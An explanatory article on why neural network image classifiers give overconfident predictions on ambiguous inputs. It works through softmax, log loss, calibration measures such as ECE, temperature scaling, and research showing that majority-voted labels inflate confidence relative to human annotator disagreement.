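# Why neural networks classify ambiguous inputs with too much confidence, and how training changes accuracy and calibration

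## How a network turns an input into a category and a confidence

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one category from a list, such as cat, dog or truck. Most current classifiers are neural networks, long chains of multiplications and additions whose constants, called weights, are set by training on examples rather than by a programmer. Batra notes in the Georgia Tech course *CS 4803 / 7643* that there is no obvious way to hard-code the recognition of a cat, as a programmer can for sorting a list of numbers. Along with the category, the network returns a probability for every category on the list, and the largest probability is its confidence.

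Networks of this kind often report a confidence close to 1 on images for which it should be much lower, either because two categories fit about equally well or because none does. The questions are where that confidence comes from, why training that improves accuracy can also make the probabilities less reliable, and how reliable a confidence score is on data unlike the training data. A real-world example is the false gun alert at Kenwood High School in Maryland in October 2025, when a detection system flagged a student who, The Baltimore Banner reported, was holding only a bag of chips.

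### From pixels to logits

To a computer, an image is a list of numbers. *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, by Krizhevsky, describes a widely used collection of small colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels. Each of the 1,024 pixels needs a red, a green and a blue value, so a photograph takes up 3,072 numbers. A grey image of two by two pixels needs only four numbers, few enough to work through by hand. Suppose brightness runs from 0 for black to 1 for white, and the four pixels have the values 1, 0, 0.5 and 0.5.

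The first layer of this toy network has two units, A and B. Each unit multiplies every pixel by a weight of its own and adds up the results:

- Unit A has the weights 1, −1, 1 and 1, so its total is 1 − 0 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.
- Unit B has the weights −1, 1, 2 and 2, so its total is −1 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 1.

A unit normally also adds a constant called the bias, which is zero here. It then applies a non-linear rule, commonly one that replaces a negative total with zero and leaves a positive total unchanged. Both totals are positive, so 2 and 1 go on to the second layer.

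The second layer does the same kind of sum with A and B in place of the pixels, once for each category. For cat the weights are 1 and 1, which gives 2 + 1 = 3. For dog they are 1 and −1, which gives 2 − 1 = 1. For truck they are −1 and 1, which gives −2 + 1 = −1. These three raw scores are the logits. (The weights are illustrative; training would produce less tidy ones.)

Without the non-linear rule, two layers would be equivalent to one, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum. *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, explains that a single layer can separate categories only with flat boundaries. The textbook chapter *Feedforward Deep Networks* describes how, with the rule, each layer of a trained network can bend and stretch the space of inputs so that the categories become easier to separate. Real networks differ from the toy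 example mainly in scale. A single layer connecting 3,072 pixel values to ten categories already has 30,720 weights, and deep networks often have millions.

This arithmetic doesn't limit how large or small a logit can be. In an example from a Georgia Tech lecture, four pixel values on a larger brightness scale give scores of −96.8 for cat and 437.9 for dog. These scores rank the categories, but they are not probabilities.

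### From logits to confidence

The softmax formula makes the conversion. It raises the constant e, about 2.718, to the power of each logit, then divides each result by the sum of the results. For the logits 3, 1 and −1, the powers are 20.09, 2.72 and 0.37, and their sum is 23.17. The outputs are therefore 0.87 for cat, 0.12 for dog and 0.02 for truck (these add up to slightly more than 1 because of rounding). The network's category is cat, and its confidence is 0.87.

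The name "softmax" comes from Bridle's 1989 conference paper, *Training Stochastic Model Recognition Algorithms as Networks*. Bridle wanted outputs that were all positive and summed to one, and pointed out that the formula preserves the order of the logits. It acts as a smooth version of picking the largest logit.

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. If the cat logit is 2 higher than the dog logit, softmax makes cat e² (about 7.4) times as probable as dog, whether the logits are 3 and 1 or 103 and 101.

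Multiplying every logit by the same number greater than 1, however, widens the gaps between them. Doubling the logits in the example gives 6, 2 and −2. The logit for cat is now 4 higher than the logit for dog, so cat is about 55 times as probable as dog, and the confidence rises to 0.98.

| Logits (cat, dog, truck) | Cat | Dog | Truck | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 (halved) | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | cat |
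| 3, 1, −1 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 | cat |
| 6, 2, −2 (doubled) | 0.98 | 0.02 | under 0.001 | cat |

The picture and its category are the same in every row. If the logits were doubled for every picture, the network would be right and wrong on exactly the same pictures as before, but with more confidence each time. Accuracy, the share of inputs whose first-ranked category is correct, depends on the order of the logits, while confidence depends on the gaps between them. Two networks can therefore have identical accuracy and very different confidence, so accuracy alone can't show whether a confidence of 0.98 should have been 0.87 or 0.67.

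Softmax therefore does not make a number trustworthy. According to course notes from the University of Illinois, the outputs "look like probabilities (for folks who want to see them as probabilities)". All three rows of the table have the form of probabilities, but only data can show whether any of them matches how often such pictures are cats.

### How training sets the weights

A network starts with random weights, so its first logits carry no useful information about the picture. Training requires labeled examples, where the label is the category that the training data give as correct. Software writes the label as a list with a 1 for that category and a 0 for each of the others, so cat is (1, 0, 0). This list is a set of probabilities that assigns all the probability to one category, so it can be compared directly with the softmax output.

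Log loss measures the disagreement between the network's probabilities and the label. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the labelled category. If the label is cat, the loss is −log 0.867, or 0.143. If the label were dog, the loss would be 2.14, and for truck it would be 4.14. The loss approaches zero as the probability of the labelled category approaches 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0, so a confident mistake produces a large loss.

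Bridle offers a way to understand why the loss uses a logarithm. If we chose a category for each training picture at random, according to the network's probabilities, the chance of matching every label in the training set would be the product of the probabilities given to the labelled categories. Maximizing that product is the same as minimizing the sum of the log losses.

Training uses log loss instead of accuracy because accuracy usually does not show which small changes to the weights would help. Accuracy depends on the margin, which is the logit of the labelled category minus the highest logit among the others (3 − 1 = 2 in the example). The answer is right when the margin is above zero and wrong when it is below. A tiny change in the weights usually leaves every margin on the same side of zero, so accuracy stays the same, while log loss responds to every small change.

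Gradient descent uses the gradient, which is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each adjustable number. Each slope is how fast the loss rises as that number increases. Gradient descent changes every number slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then recomputes the slopes and repeats.

For the logits, the slopes have a remarkably simple form. Write c, d and t for the logits of cat, dog and truck. With cat as the label, substituting the softmax formula into the log loss gives

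loss = log(exp(c) + exp(d) + exp(t)) − c

The slope with respect to d is exp(d) divided by the sum of the three exponentials, which is just the predicted probability of dog. The same goes for truck. For cat, the final term takes away 1, leaving the predicted probability of cat minus 1. The gradient on the logits is thus the predicted probabilities minus the label:

(0.867, 0.117, 0.016) − (1, 0, 0) = (−0.133, 0.117, 0.016)

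One update with a step size of 1 subtracts this list from the logits. The cat logit rises from 3 to 3.133, while dog falls from 1 to 0.883 and truck from −1 to −1.016. Softmax then gives cat a probability of 0.892 instead of 0.867, and the loss falls from 0.143 to 0.114. If the label had been dog, the gradient would have been much larger, at (0.867, −0.883, 0.016). A step of the same size would have cut cat's probability to 0.55 and raised dog's to 0.43.

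In practice, an update changes the weights, which changes the logits. The slope for a weight in the last layer is the slope for its logit times the value that the weight multiplies. Unit A has the value 2 in the example, so the slope for the weight from A to cat is −0.133 × 2, or −0.266. For the weight from B to cat, it is −0.133. With a step size of 0.2, those two weights go from 1 and 1 to about 1.053 and 1.027, and the new cat logit is 2 × 1.053 + 1.027, which is 3.133 again. For earlier layers, software calculates the slopes with backpropagation, which Turcotte (2025) describes in lecture notes as a systematic method for calculating the derivatives of the loss. A normal update averages the slopes over a batch of pictures, and training goes through the whole collection many times.

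The network already classified this picture correctly before the update, so the update raised its confidence without improving accuracy. Because softmax never gives any category a probability of exactly 1, the gradient never quite reaches zero, and long training can keep enlarging the logits of pictures that the network already classifies correctly.

### Accuracy on data held out from training

Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Classification* states, "High accuracy on the training set means nothing." A program that stored every training picture with its label would score 100% on those pictures but would have to guess at any new one. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Deep Learning* notes that deep networks usually have enough capacity to fit every training example perfectly. A network with a perfect training score may therefore have learned a great deal about cats or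 very little.

The remedy is to keep some labelled data out of training. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls the split into training and test sets the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends. CIFAR-10 comes with 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, and gradient descent uses only the training images. Researchers often set aside another portion, the validation set, to choose between versions of a network or adjust its settings. If they used the test set for this, information about it would leak into the design, and the test score would no longer be a fair estimate of performance on new images.

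The size of the test set limits how precisely a network's error rate can be measured. *Dive into Deep Learning* calculates that about 10,000 examples put the measured error rate within one percentage point of the true rate with 95% confidence, even in the worst case, when the network is wrong half the time. The estimate is more precise for very accurate networks. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) puts the accuracy of current methods on MNIST, an old collection of handwritten digits, at about 99.87%, or 13 errors per 10,000 digits. A typical confidence above 0.99 is therefore reasonable for such digits. But the accuracy figure applies to images drawn from the same source as the test set and may not hold for others.

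### A list of categories fixed before training

The designer of a classifier chooses the categories first, and the network has one logit for each. Training adjusts the weights behind those logits but never adds another. If someone feeds a photograph of a teapot to the cat-dog-truck network, softmax still turns the three logits into probabilities for cat, dog and truck. The output has no option for "none of these". Because the probabilities must sum to one, the confidence, which is the largest of them, is always at least one third with three categories and at least one tenth with ten.

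A teapot might produce low logits for every category, but the softmax probabilities would not show this, because they depend only on the differences between logits. Logits of −97, −99 and −101 have the same gaps as 3, 1 and −1, so they also give cat a probability of 0.87.

Using the formula also means assuming that every input belongs to exactly one category. When several categories can apply at once, as in a photograph of a cat beside a dog, engineers can instead give each category its own yes-or-no probability, and these need not sum to one. Most standard test collections give each image one label and use categories designed not to overlap. In CIFAR-10, Krizhevsky defined "automobile" to include sedans and SUVs and "truck" to include only big trucks, and he left pickup trucks out of both. A person could reasonably call a pickup either one. Given a picture of a pickup, a network trained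 on CIFAR-10 still computes ten logits and picks the category with the largest.

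## Calibration: when a stated confidence is right

A single day can't confirm or refute a forecast of a 60% chance of rain, since either outcome was possible. Many such days can. If it rains on about 60% of them, the forecasts are calibrated. The same test works for a network's confidence: of all the pictures that it classifies with a confidence of 0.8, about 80% should turn out to be right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

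P(the first-ranked category is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

where the vertical bar means "given that".

This definition covers only the largest probability. *h-calibration* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) contrasts it with canonical calibration, a stricter version that covers the probabilities of all the categories. Among all the pictures for which softmax gives 0.87 for cat, 0.12 for dog and 0.02 for truck, canonical calibration requires about 87% to be cats, 12% to be dogs and 2% to be trucks. Researchers often settle for the looser version because the stricter one needs far more data as the number of categories grows.

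Calibration matters to anyone who acts on a stated probability. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, use the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Suppose carrying one on a dry day means a loss of 0.1, and going without one in the rain means a loss of 0.9. If the chance of rain is p, the average loss is 0.1 × (1 − p) with an umbrella and 0.9 × p without one, so carrying is better whenever p is above 0.1. Carrying an umbrella whenever the forecast is above 0.1 is therefore the best rule for someone who has only the forecast, provided the forecasts are calibrated. If they aren't, a different threshold might be better.

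### Reliability diagrams and ECE

Suppose a network sorts 100 test pictures into cats and dogs, with these results:

| Confidence | Predictions | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 51 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 0.65 | 40 | 26 | 0.65 | 0 |

A reliability diagram plots such results, with confidence along the bottom and the share of right answers up the side. If calibration is perfect, every point lies on the diagonal. Here the 0.65 group is on the diagonal and the 0.95 group is below it, which indicates overconfidence. As Guo and colleagues note, the diagram does not show how many predictions each point represents, so a large gap may come from very few pictures.

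Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number. Exact confidences rarely repeat in practice, so the usual method sorts predictions into bins, such as 0.9 to 1, and compares accuracy with mean confidence in each. It then averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

ECE = sum over bins of (predictions in bin ÷ all predictions) × |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|

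For the 100 pictures, this is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.06.

Overall accuracy is 77% and mean confidence is 83%, so the network is overconfident by 6 percentage points. This gap equals the ECE only because neither group is underconfident. If 30 of the 40 predictions at 0.65 had been right, accuracy would have been 81%, just 2 points below mean confidence. But the ECE would have risen to 0.10, because overconfidence in one bin does not cancel underconfidence in another.

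### Accuracy and ranking are separate from calibration

Replacing every 0.95 with 0.85 would reduce the ECE to zero. The predicted categories would not change, so the accuracy would stay at 77%. Replacing all 100 confidences with 0.77 would also give an ECE of zero and an accuracy of 77%, but the confidences would no longer help anyone decide which predictions to double-check.

The constant confidence does not rank right answers above wrong ones. A common measure of ranking is how often a randomly chosen right prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting a tie as half. The original network scores 64%. Changing 0.95 to 0.85 does not change this score, because the order stays the same. With 0.77 throughout, every pair is a tie, so the score is 50%, the same as for random confidences.

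A classifier can ignore its input and still be calibrated. Gopalan and Hu point out that a predictor that always gives the average outcome is perfectly calibrated. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecast of 30% every day is calibrated, but it doesn't distinguish wet days from dry ones. Similarly, with ten equally common categories, a program that gives each a probability of 0.1 for every picture is calibrated, but it is right only one time in ten.

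### Subgroups, single pictures and changing data

A network can be calibrated on average but much too confident on some inputs and not confident enough on others. Suppose that 20 of the 40 pictures at 0.65 are daylight photographs and 20 are night photographs, and that the network classifies 19 of the daylight photographs and 7 of the night ones correctly. Its accuracy on all 40 pictures is 65%, which matches its confidence, but it is right on 95% of the daylight photographs and only 35% of the night ones. Gopalan and Hu describe a similar problem in medicine, where a predictor of disease risk is calibrated for the general population but not for patients with a certain medical history.

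Multicalibration is stricter than calibration because it requires probabilities to be calibrated within each of many subgroups. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) reports that it has seen limited use in industry, and attributes this to methods that require engineers to specify the subgroups by hand, scale poorly, or can worsen log loss.

Calibration does not settle the probability for a single picture, because two calibrated classifiers can disagree about it. For a night photograph, the first classifier gives a category 0.65, its frequency among all 40 pictures, but a second classifier that took the lighting into account could give it 0.35, its frequency among the 20 night photographs. *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (2025) notes that only the Bayes-optimal predictor, which gives the true probability of each label for each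 input, is trustworthy for every individual. Nobody can look up those probabilities, since a data set usually has just one label per picture, but asking many people to label an ambiguous picture can help estimate them.

Calibration also depends on the mix of pictures. If night photographs made up nine in ten of the pictures given 0.65 confidence, instead of half, the same network, with unchanged weights, would be right on 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.35, or 41%, of them. A calibration result therefore applies only to the distribution the test pictures came from, and it may not hold if that distribution shifts.

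### Proper scoring rules

ECE doesn't measure how informative the probabilities are, and accuracy ignores confidence. A scoring rule reflects both informativeness and confidence by giving each prediction a penalty that depends on its probabilities and the label. Two such rules are log loss and the Brier score. The Brier score is the sum of the squared differences between the probabilities and the label, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If the probabilities are 0.867 for cat, 0.117 for dog and 0.016 for a third class, the Brier score is 0.03 when the label is cat and 1.53 when it is dog. The Brier score is at most 2, whereas log loss has no upper limit.

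Both rules are proper, which means that the true probabilities get the lowest average penalty. Suppose that pictures of a certain kind are cats with probability q and dogs otherwise, and that a network gives cat a probability of p. The average log loss is

−q log(p) − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

and its slope with respect to p is (p − q) ÷ (p(1 − p)). The slope is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it, so the minimum is at p = q. For the Brier score, the slope is 4(p − q), which gives the same minimum.

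The absolute difference between the probability and the outcome is not a proper score. Its average is q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p, which keeps falling until p reaches 1 if q is above one half. A forecaster would therefore get the best score on average by rounding a 60% chance up to certainty.

Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, build on a decomposition of proper losses into two parts. The calibration error is the part that the best possible adjustment of the probabilities would remove. The refinement error is the part that would remain, and it is small when the network's outputs separate the categories well. In the example with 100 pictures, the best adjustment changes 0.95 to 0.85:

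| Confidences | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.65 (original) | 0.06 | 0.347 | 0.555 |
| 0.85 and 0.65 | 0 | 0.335 | 0.513 |
| 0.77 throughout | 0 | 0.354 | 0.539 |

The original network's Brier score of 0.347 consists of 0.012 calibration error and 0.335 refinement error. By this score, the network is better than the constant 0.77, despite its worse ECE. Under log loss, the constant is better, because each of the network's nine wrong answers at 0.95 adds a penalty of about 3. Proper scores can rank two imperfect classifiers differently, even though the true probabilities are the best answer under all of them.

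### Faults of ECE and newer measures

The example has only two confidence levels, so the bins are easy to choose. With real data, the choice can change the result. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out that opposite errors can cancel inside a bin. Suppose the bin from 0.9 to 1 contains 50 predictions at 0.92, with 49 right, and 50 at 0.98, with 46 right. Accuracy and mean confidence are both 0.95, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE, although accuracy and confidence differ by 0.06 in each half.

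Gopalan and Hu discuss a more extreme case, with equal numbers of cats and dogs and a predictor that gives a 0.501 chance of "cat" to every cat and 0.499 to every dog. With an even number of equal-width bins, the boundary at 0.5 separates the cats from the dogs, and the ECE is close to 0.5. With an odd number, both groups fall into the middle bin, and the ECE is close to zero.

Chance also inflates ECE. If a network is perfectly calibrated at 0.65, 40 predictions at that level will include 26 right answers on average, but a typical sample will have about three more or three fewer. Chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.06, and gaps in opposite directions don't cancel because ECE counts both as positive. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap in the 0.95 group, where 51 answers were right and calibration would predict 57. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of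 estimating calibration error on data with artificial labels, for which the true error was known. In the two-category tests, most methods that fit and measure on the same data, as binned ECE does, overestimated the error in 69 to 98% of trials.

Chatterjee and Barber (2026) prove in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* that, without assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of ECE, however large the sample. Exact confidence values rarely repeat, so any estimate has to assume that predictions with similar confidence are about equally reliable.

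Their own measure, rankECE, needs no bins. It sorts the predictions by probability, subtracts each probability from its outcome (1 or 0), and multiplies each difference by the next one in the list. Where the probabilities are too high, neighbouring differences tend to both be negative, so their products are positive on average. Where they are calibrated, positive and negative products cancel on average. The expected value of rankECE is zero only under perfect calibration, and it never exceeds the true error as measured by the version of ECE that squares the gaps.

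V-ECE instead fits a correction to the probabilities on part of the test data and measures how much the correction helps on the rest. A poor correction can only lower the estimate, so the method does not overestimate the calibration error on average. It can also measure overconfidence and underconfidence separately.

Two further measures in Gopalan and Hu's survey address other weaknesses. Smooth calibration error changes only slightly when the predictions change slightly, which removes the jump between 0.499 and 0.501. Calibration decision loss is the most a person could lose on average, in any decision with payoffs between 0 and 1, by taking the probabilities at face value. It is always between the square of the ECE and twice the ECE, so for an ECE of 0.06 it could be anywhere from 0.0036 to 0.12.

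### Temperature scaling

Multiplying all the logits by one number changes the confidence but not the category, so dividing them by a suitable number can correct the confidence. Temperature scaling finds that number, called the temperature or T, in five steps:

1. Finish training, and leave the weights unchanged from then on.
2. Run held-out labelled pictures through the network and store their logits.
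3. Divide all these logits by a trial value of T, apply softmax, and calculate the average log loss.
4. Search for the value of T that gives the lowest average.
5. Divide the logits of every new picture by this T before applying softmax.

If the search gives T = 2, the doubled logits of 6, 2 and −2 become 3, 1 and −1 again, and the confidence drops from 0.98 to 0.87. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence, and a temperature below 1 raises it.

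The search takes a fraction of a second. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that the loss has a single lowest point as long as the network misclassifies at least one held-out picture. If it misclassifies none, lowering T always reduces the loss, and the fit pushes every confidence towards 1. A network can make no mistakes by luck when the held-out set is small, and one safeguard is to forbid values of T below 1.

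Minimizing log loss a second time helps even though training usually minimizes the same loss. Mattei and Loureiro discuss one explanation, that a network with a huge number of weights can overfit its training pictures, while a single number fitted to fresh pictures is unlikely to overfit. They add that theoretical work on large models suggests the explanation is more complicated.

Guo and colleagues used the method to reduce the ECE of a 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3% on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. With 10,000 test images, neither chance nor the choice of bins plausibly explains so large a drop, though either could explain a difference of a few tenths of a point between two methods.

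But one number can't correct every pattern of errors. For the 100 cat and dog pictures, the best T is about 1.64, which changes 0.95 to 0.86 and 0.65 to 0.59. The first group is now nearly calibrated, but the second, which was perfectly calibrated before, is now underconfident, so the ECE falls only to about 0.03.

Temperature scaling also can't reorder the categories for a picture, so it can't correct wrong answers. Mattei and Loureiro prove that it is the only linear adjustment of the logits that never changes the chosen category. A more flexible method, matrix scaling, replaces each logit with a weighted sum of all the logits plus a constant. With 100 categories, it has 10,100 numbers to fit. In Guo and colleagues' test, it overfitted and raised the ECE of the same CIFAR-100 network to 25.5%.

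Newer versions of matrix scaling limit overfitting by penalizing large adjustments. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compared dozens of correction methods in nearly 2,000 experiments. It ranked them by improvement in Brier score, because a method could achieve a near-perfect ECE by replacing every prediction with the base rate. In the main image tests with more than two categories, one of the new versions beat close to 95% of its competitors on average. Ordinary matrix scaling was not much better than temperature scaling across the benchmark's multi-category tests.

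Temperature scaling keeps the order of the categories for each picture, but with more than two categories it can change which of two pictures has the higher confidence. In an example from *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025), picture A has probabilities of 0.45, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.05, while picture B has 0.40, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.20. A temperature of 0.3 raises A's confidence to 0.59 but B's to 0.77, because A has a close second choice and B does not. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) gives a similar example but argues that such reversals affect very few inputs.

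Temperature scaling always gives two pictures with the same logits the same corrected confidence. If a clear photograph of a cat and a photograph of a teapot both produce the logits 6, 2 and −2, a temperature of 2 gives both a confidence of 0.87. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) makes the same criticism of every method that works from the confidence score alone. Some researchers have trained a second network to set a different temperature for each input, but that network can give the cat and the teapot different temperatures only if it uses something besides the logits.

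## Ambiguous inputs: when several categories fit

An input is ambiguous if careful people disagree about it because more than one category fits. Researchers measure this by asking many people to label the same input. The shares who choose each label form the annotator distribution. If 36 of 51 people call a blurry photograph a cat and 15 call it a dog, the distribution is about 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog, while the voted label is just "cat".

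Entropy is a common summary of the disagreement. It is the sum of each share times its logarithm, with the sign reversed. Dividing it by the logarithm of the number of categories gives a scale from 0, when everyone agrees, to 1, when the votes are spread evenly over all the categories. With ten categories, a 70/30 split has a normalized entropy of 0.27.

An ambiguous photograph is different from a clear one with a wrong label. If all 51 people say "cat" and the data set says "dog", the data set is probably wrong, and someone can correct it. No single label would fully describe the photograph with the 36/15 split. An image can also be clear to people but hard for a network. If everyone says "cat" and the network gives cat a probability of 0.5, better training could remove the network's uncertainty, but it couldn't remove a split among people. The network can have a high log loss in all three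 cases, so a data set with one label per image can't tell them apart. (Inputs that fit none of the categories are a separate problem.)

### The CIFAR-10H data set

Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, collected about 51 labels for each of the 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set. They recruited 2,571 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person sorted 200 images, 20 from each category, by clicking one of ten labels shown in shuffled order around the image. An obvious image appeared every 20 images as an attention check. The researchers excluded the 14 people who scored below 75% on these checks and published the remaining 511,400 judgments as CIFAR-10H.

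They chose CIFAR-10 partly because its images are small. People make so few errors on sharp photographs of clearly different things that measuring their disagreement would take far more judgments. Even in CIFAR-10H, most of the disagreement is in about 30% of the images. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, 2026) reports that the annotators were unanimous on 36% of the images. When they disagreed, they were often split between related categories, such as cat and dog or deer and horse.

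### Network confidence compared with human disagreement

If a network's confidence reflected ambiguity, it would be lower on images that people label differently. Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimation by Human Perception versus Neural Models*, tested this by correlating the entropy of human labels with the entropy of network probabilities. Across six ways of training networks or estimating their uncertainty, the highest correlation was 0.24 on CIFAR-10H and 0.35 on ImageNet-16H, a collection of photographs with added noise. At a correlation of 0.24, the network's uncertainty accounts for only about 6% of the variation in human disagreement.

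On a third collection, CIFAR-N, Mendes and his co-authors found no significant correlation. But CIFAR-N and ImageNet-16H have only about four to six labels per image, so their estimates of human disagreement are noisy, and noise weakens any correlation. The CIFAR-10H result is more reliable because that collection has about 50 labels per image.

Singh and Pakrashi compared people with eight networks from three families. All eight had high accuracy on CIFAR-10. The rank correlation between a network's uncertainty and human disagreement was between 0.24 and 0.35, similar to the earlier result. They also counted how often the people and the networks were unanimous:

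| CIFAR-10H images | All eight networks agree | Networks split |
|---|---|---|
| All annotators agree | 33.1% | 2.6% |
| Annotators split | 50.4% | 13.9% |

The 50.4% figure counts an image as split even if only one person out of about 51 disagreed, so it can overstate how many images are ambiguous. If each person clicked the wrong label 1% of the time, about 40% of perfectly clear images would have at least one wrong vote.

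A test with a confidence threshold is less sensitive to stray votes. Singh and Pakrashi kept only the 84% of images on which the networks' average confidence was above 0.95. The mean normalized entropy of the human labels was 0.057 on these images, compared with 0.075 on the whole test set, so these images accounted for almost two-thirds of the total disagreement. A system that sent only images below the threshold to a human reviewer would miss that disagreement.

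The correlations were higher, at 0.41 to 0.55, on FER+, a collection of small greyscale photographs of faces that up to ten people had sorted into eight emotions. Singh and Pakrashi note that the FER+ training labels come from majority votes, while those of CIFAR-10 do not. But FER+ also has over three times as much disagreement on average, which gives a network more to track, so it's unclear which difference explains the higher correlations.

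Log loss gives a similar result. Peterson and colleagues trained eight types of network on the ordinary CIFAR-10 labels. One of them, PyramidNet, had a log loss of 0.12 against those labels but 0.54 against the annotator distributions. The annotator distributions have an average entropy of about 0.17, so even perfect predictions would have that much loss against them, but this accounts for less than half of the 0.42 difference. Higher accuracy didn't bring a closer match to people. Shake-Shake, the most advanced of the eight, was not among the three closest.

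### Why voted labels produce confidence

Part of the explanation lies in the labels themselves. The argument has three premises:

1. The average log loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the shares of the labels in the training data.
2. Voting changes those shares. If 70% of people call an image a cat and 30% call it a dog, its only label is "cat", so a 70/30 split becomes 100/0.
3. A flexible network can fit the new target by making the cat logit much larger than the dog logit on images of this kind.

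It follows that training will push the confidence on such an image towards 1, although only 70% of people would agree with the answer. The table shows the loss for two possible predictions:

| Predicted probability of cat | Log loss against the 70/30 split | Log loss against the voted label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| 0.99 | 1.39 | 0.01 |

For a prediction of 0.99, the loss against the human split is −0.7 log(0.99) − 0.3 log(0.01), or 0.007 + 1.382. Nearly all of this loss comes from the 30% of people who say "dog". If the target is the voted label instead, that term disappears, and a prediction of 0.99 has a lower loss than 0.7.

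The gradient for each logit is the predicted probability minus the target. If both are 0.7 for cat, the gradient is zero and the cat logit doesn't change. If the prediction is 0.7 but the target is 1, the gradient is −0.3, so the next update raises the logit further.

The first premise is a mathematical fact and the second is arithmetic, but the third can be false. If people split almost evenly, similar images will get different voted labels, and a network can fit all the labels only by memorizing individual images. If 70% of people would choose "cat", the majority chooses it 78% of the time with three voters, 84% with five and over 99% with 51. In training data labeled by the votes of large groups, almost all such images will therefore have the label "cat".

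A network trained on majority votes learns how likely a majority is to choose a category, which can be much higher than the chance that one person would. *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) analyzes this effect in logistic regression, a simple classifier that turns one weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. The paper assumes that annotators label independently and that the same true weights determine everyone's label probabilities. Training on every individual label then recovers the true weights, so the classifier is calibrated.

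Training on majority votes produces weights that are in the right proportions but too large. In the case that Cheng and colleagues analyse in most detail, where the inputs are normally distributed, the weights grow roughly as the square root of the number of annotators, so quadrupling the number of annotators roughly doubles the logits. Adding annotators makes the majority label more reliable, but it also makes the classifier more overconfident about which label any one person would choose.

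Voting can still be the safer choice for accuracy, even though it harms calibration. If the annotators don't behave as the model assumes, for example because some are less reliable than others, adding more individual labels per input may stop improving the classifier's category choices. Cheng and colleagues show that voted labels keep improving accuracy somewhat as the number of annotators grows.

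### Similar images with different labels

A network may be able to learn how people divide between labels from data with only one label per image. If a data set contains 100 similar blurry photographs, 70 labeled "cat" and 30 labeled "dog", a network that can't tell them apart gets the lowest loss by giving each one a 0.7 probability of being a cat.

This can work if each label is one person's judgment. If a large vote decides each label, nearly all 100 photographs will have the label "cat", and the labels won't show the network how people's judgments were split.

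The network must also be unable to memorize the labels, or training must stop before it does. If a deep network trains for long enough on fixed labels, it can become nearly certain that 70 of the photographs show cats and the other 30 show dogs. It may then be just as confident about a new photograph of the same kind.

Peterson and colleagues tested a way to avoid memorization. They took networks already trained on CIFAR-10 and trained them further on CIFAR-10H, drawing a new label at random from each image's annotator distribution on every pass through the data. An image with a 70/30 split between cat and dog would be labeled cat on some passes and dog on others, so memorizing one label wouldn't help. On images held out from this training, PyramidNet's log loss against the annotator distributions was 0.28, the same as after training on the full distributions. A network can therefore learn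 the split from single labels, as long as they vary the way people's answers do.

### Temperature scaling fitted to votes

Voted labels can also cause problems after training, because temperature scaling needs labels for the held-out data. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, compared two ways of measuring the resulting calibration. The usual one calculates ECE against voted labels. The other draws a label for each input at random from its annotator distribution, calculates ECE against those labels, and averages over 100 draws. This second method measures whether a confidence of 0.8 means that a randomly chosen annotator would agree 80% of the time.

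They began with an artificial example in which the inputs are points on a plane, in three clusters. Everyone agrees that points in the left cluster belong to category 0 and points in the right cluster to category 2. In the middle cluster, 70% of annotators choose category 1 and 30% choose category 2, so the voted label is always 1. The researchers trained a small network on the voted labels and then tried three standard corrections, also fitted to voted labels:

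| Correction | ECE against voted labels | ECE against sampled human labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.25% | 6.26% |
| Temperature scaling | 1.11% | 9.64% |
| Platt scaling | 0.68% | 9.70% |
| Histogram binning | 1.32% | 9.65% |

Platt scaling fits a multiplier and a constant for each category's logit, while histogram binning replaces each confidence with the accuracy in its bin. All three corrections improved the usual measure and worsened the other measure. The network was somewhat underconfident about the voted labels, so temperature scaling fitted a temperature of 0.62, which raises confidence. With two categories, this temperature would raise a confidence of 0.90 to 0.97. But in the middle cluster, only 70% of the annotators agree with the voted label.

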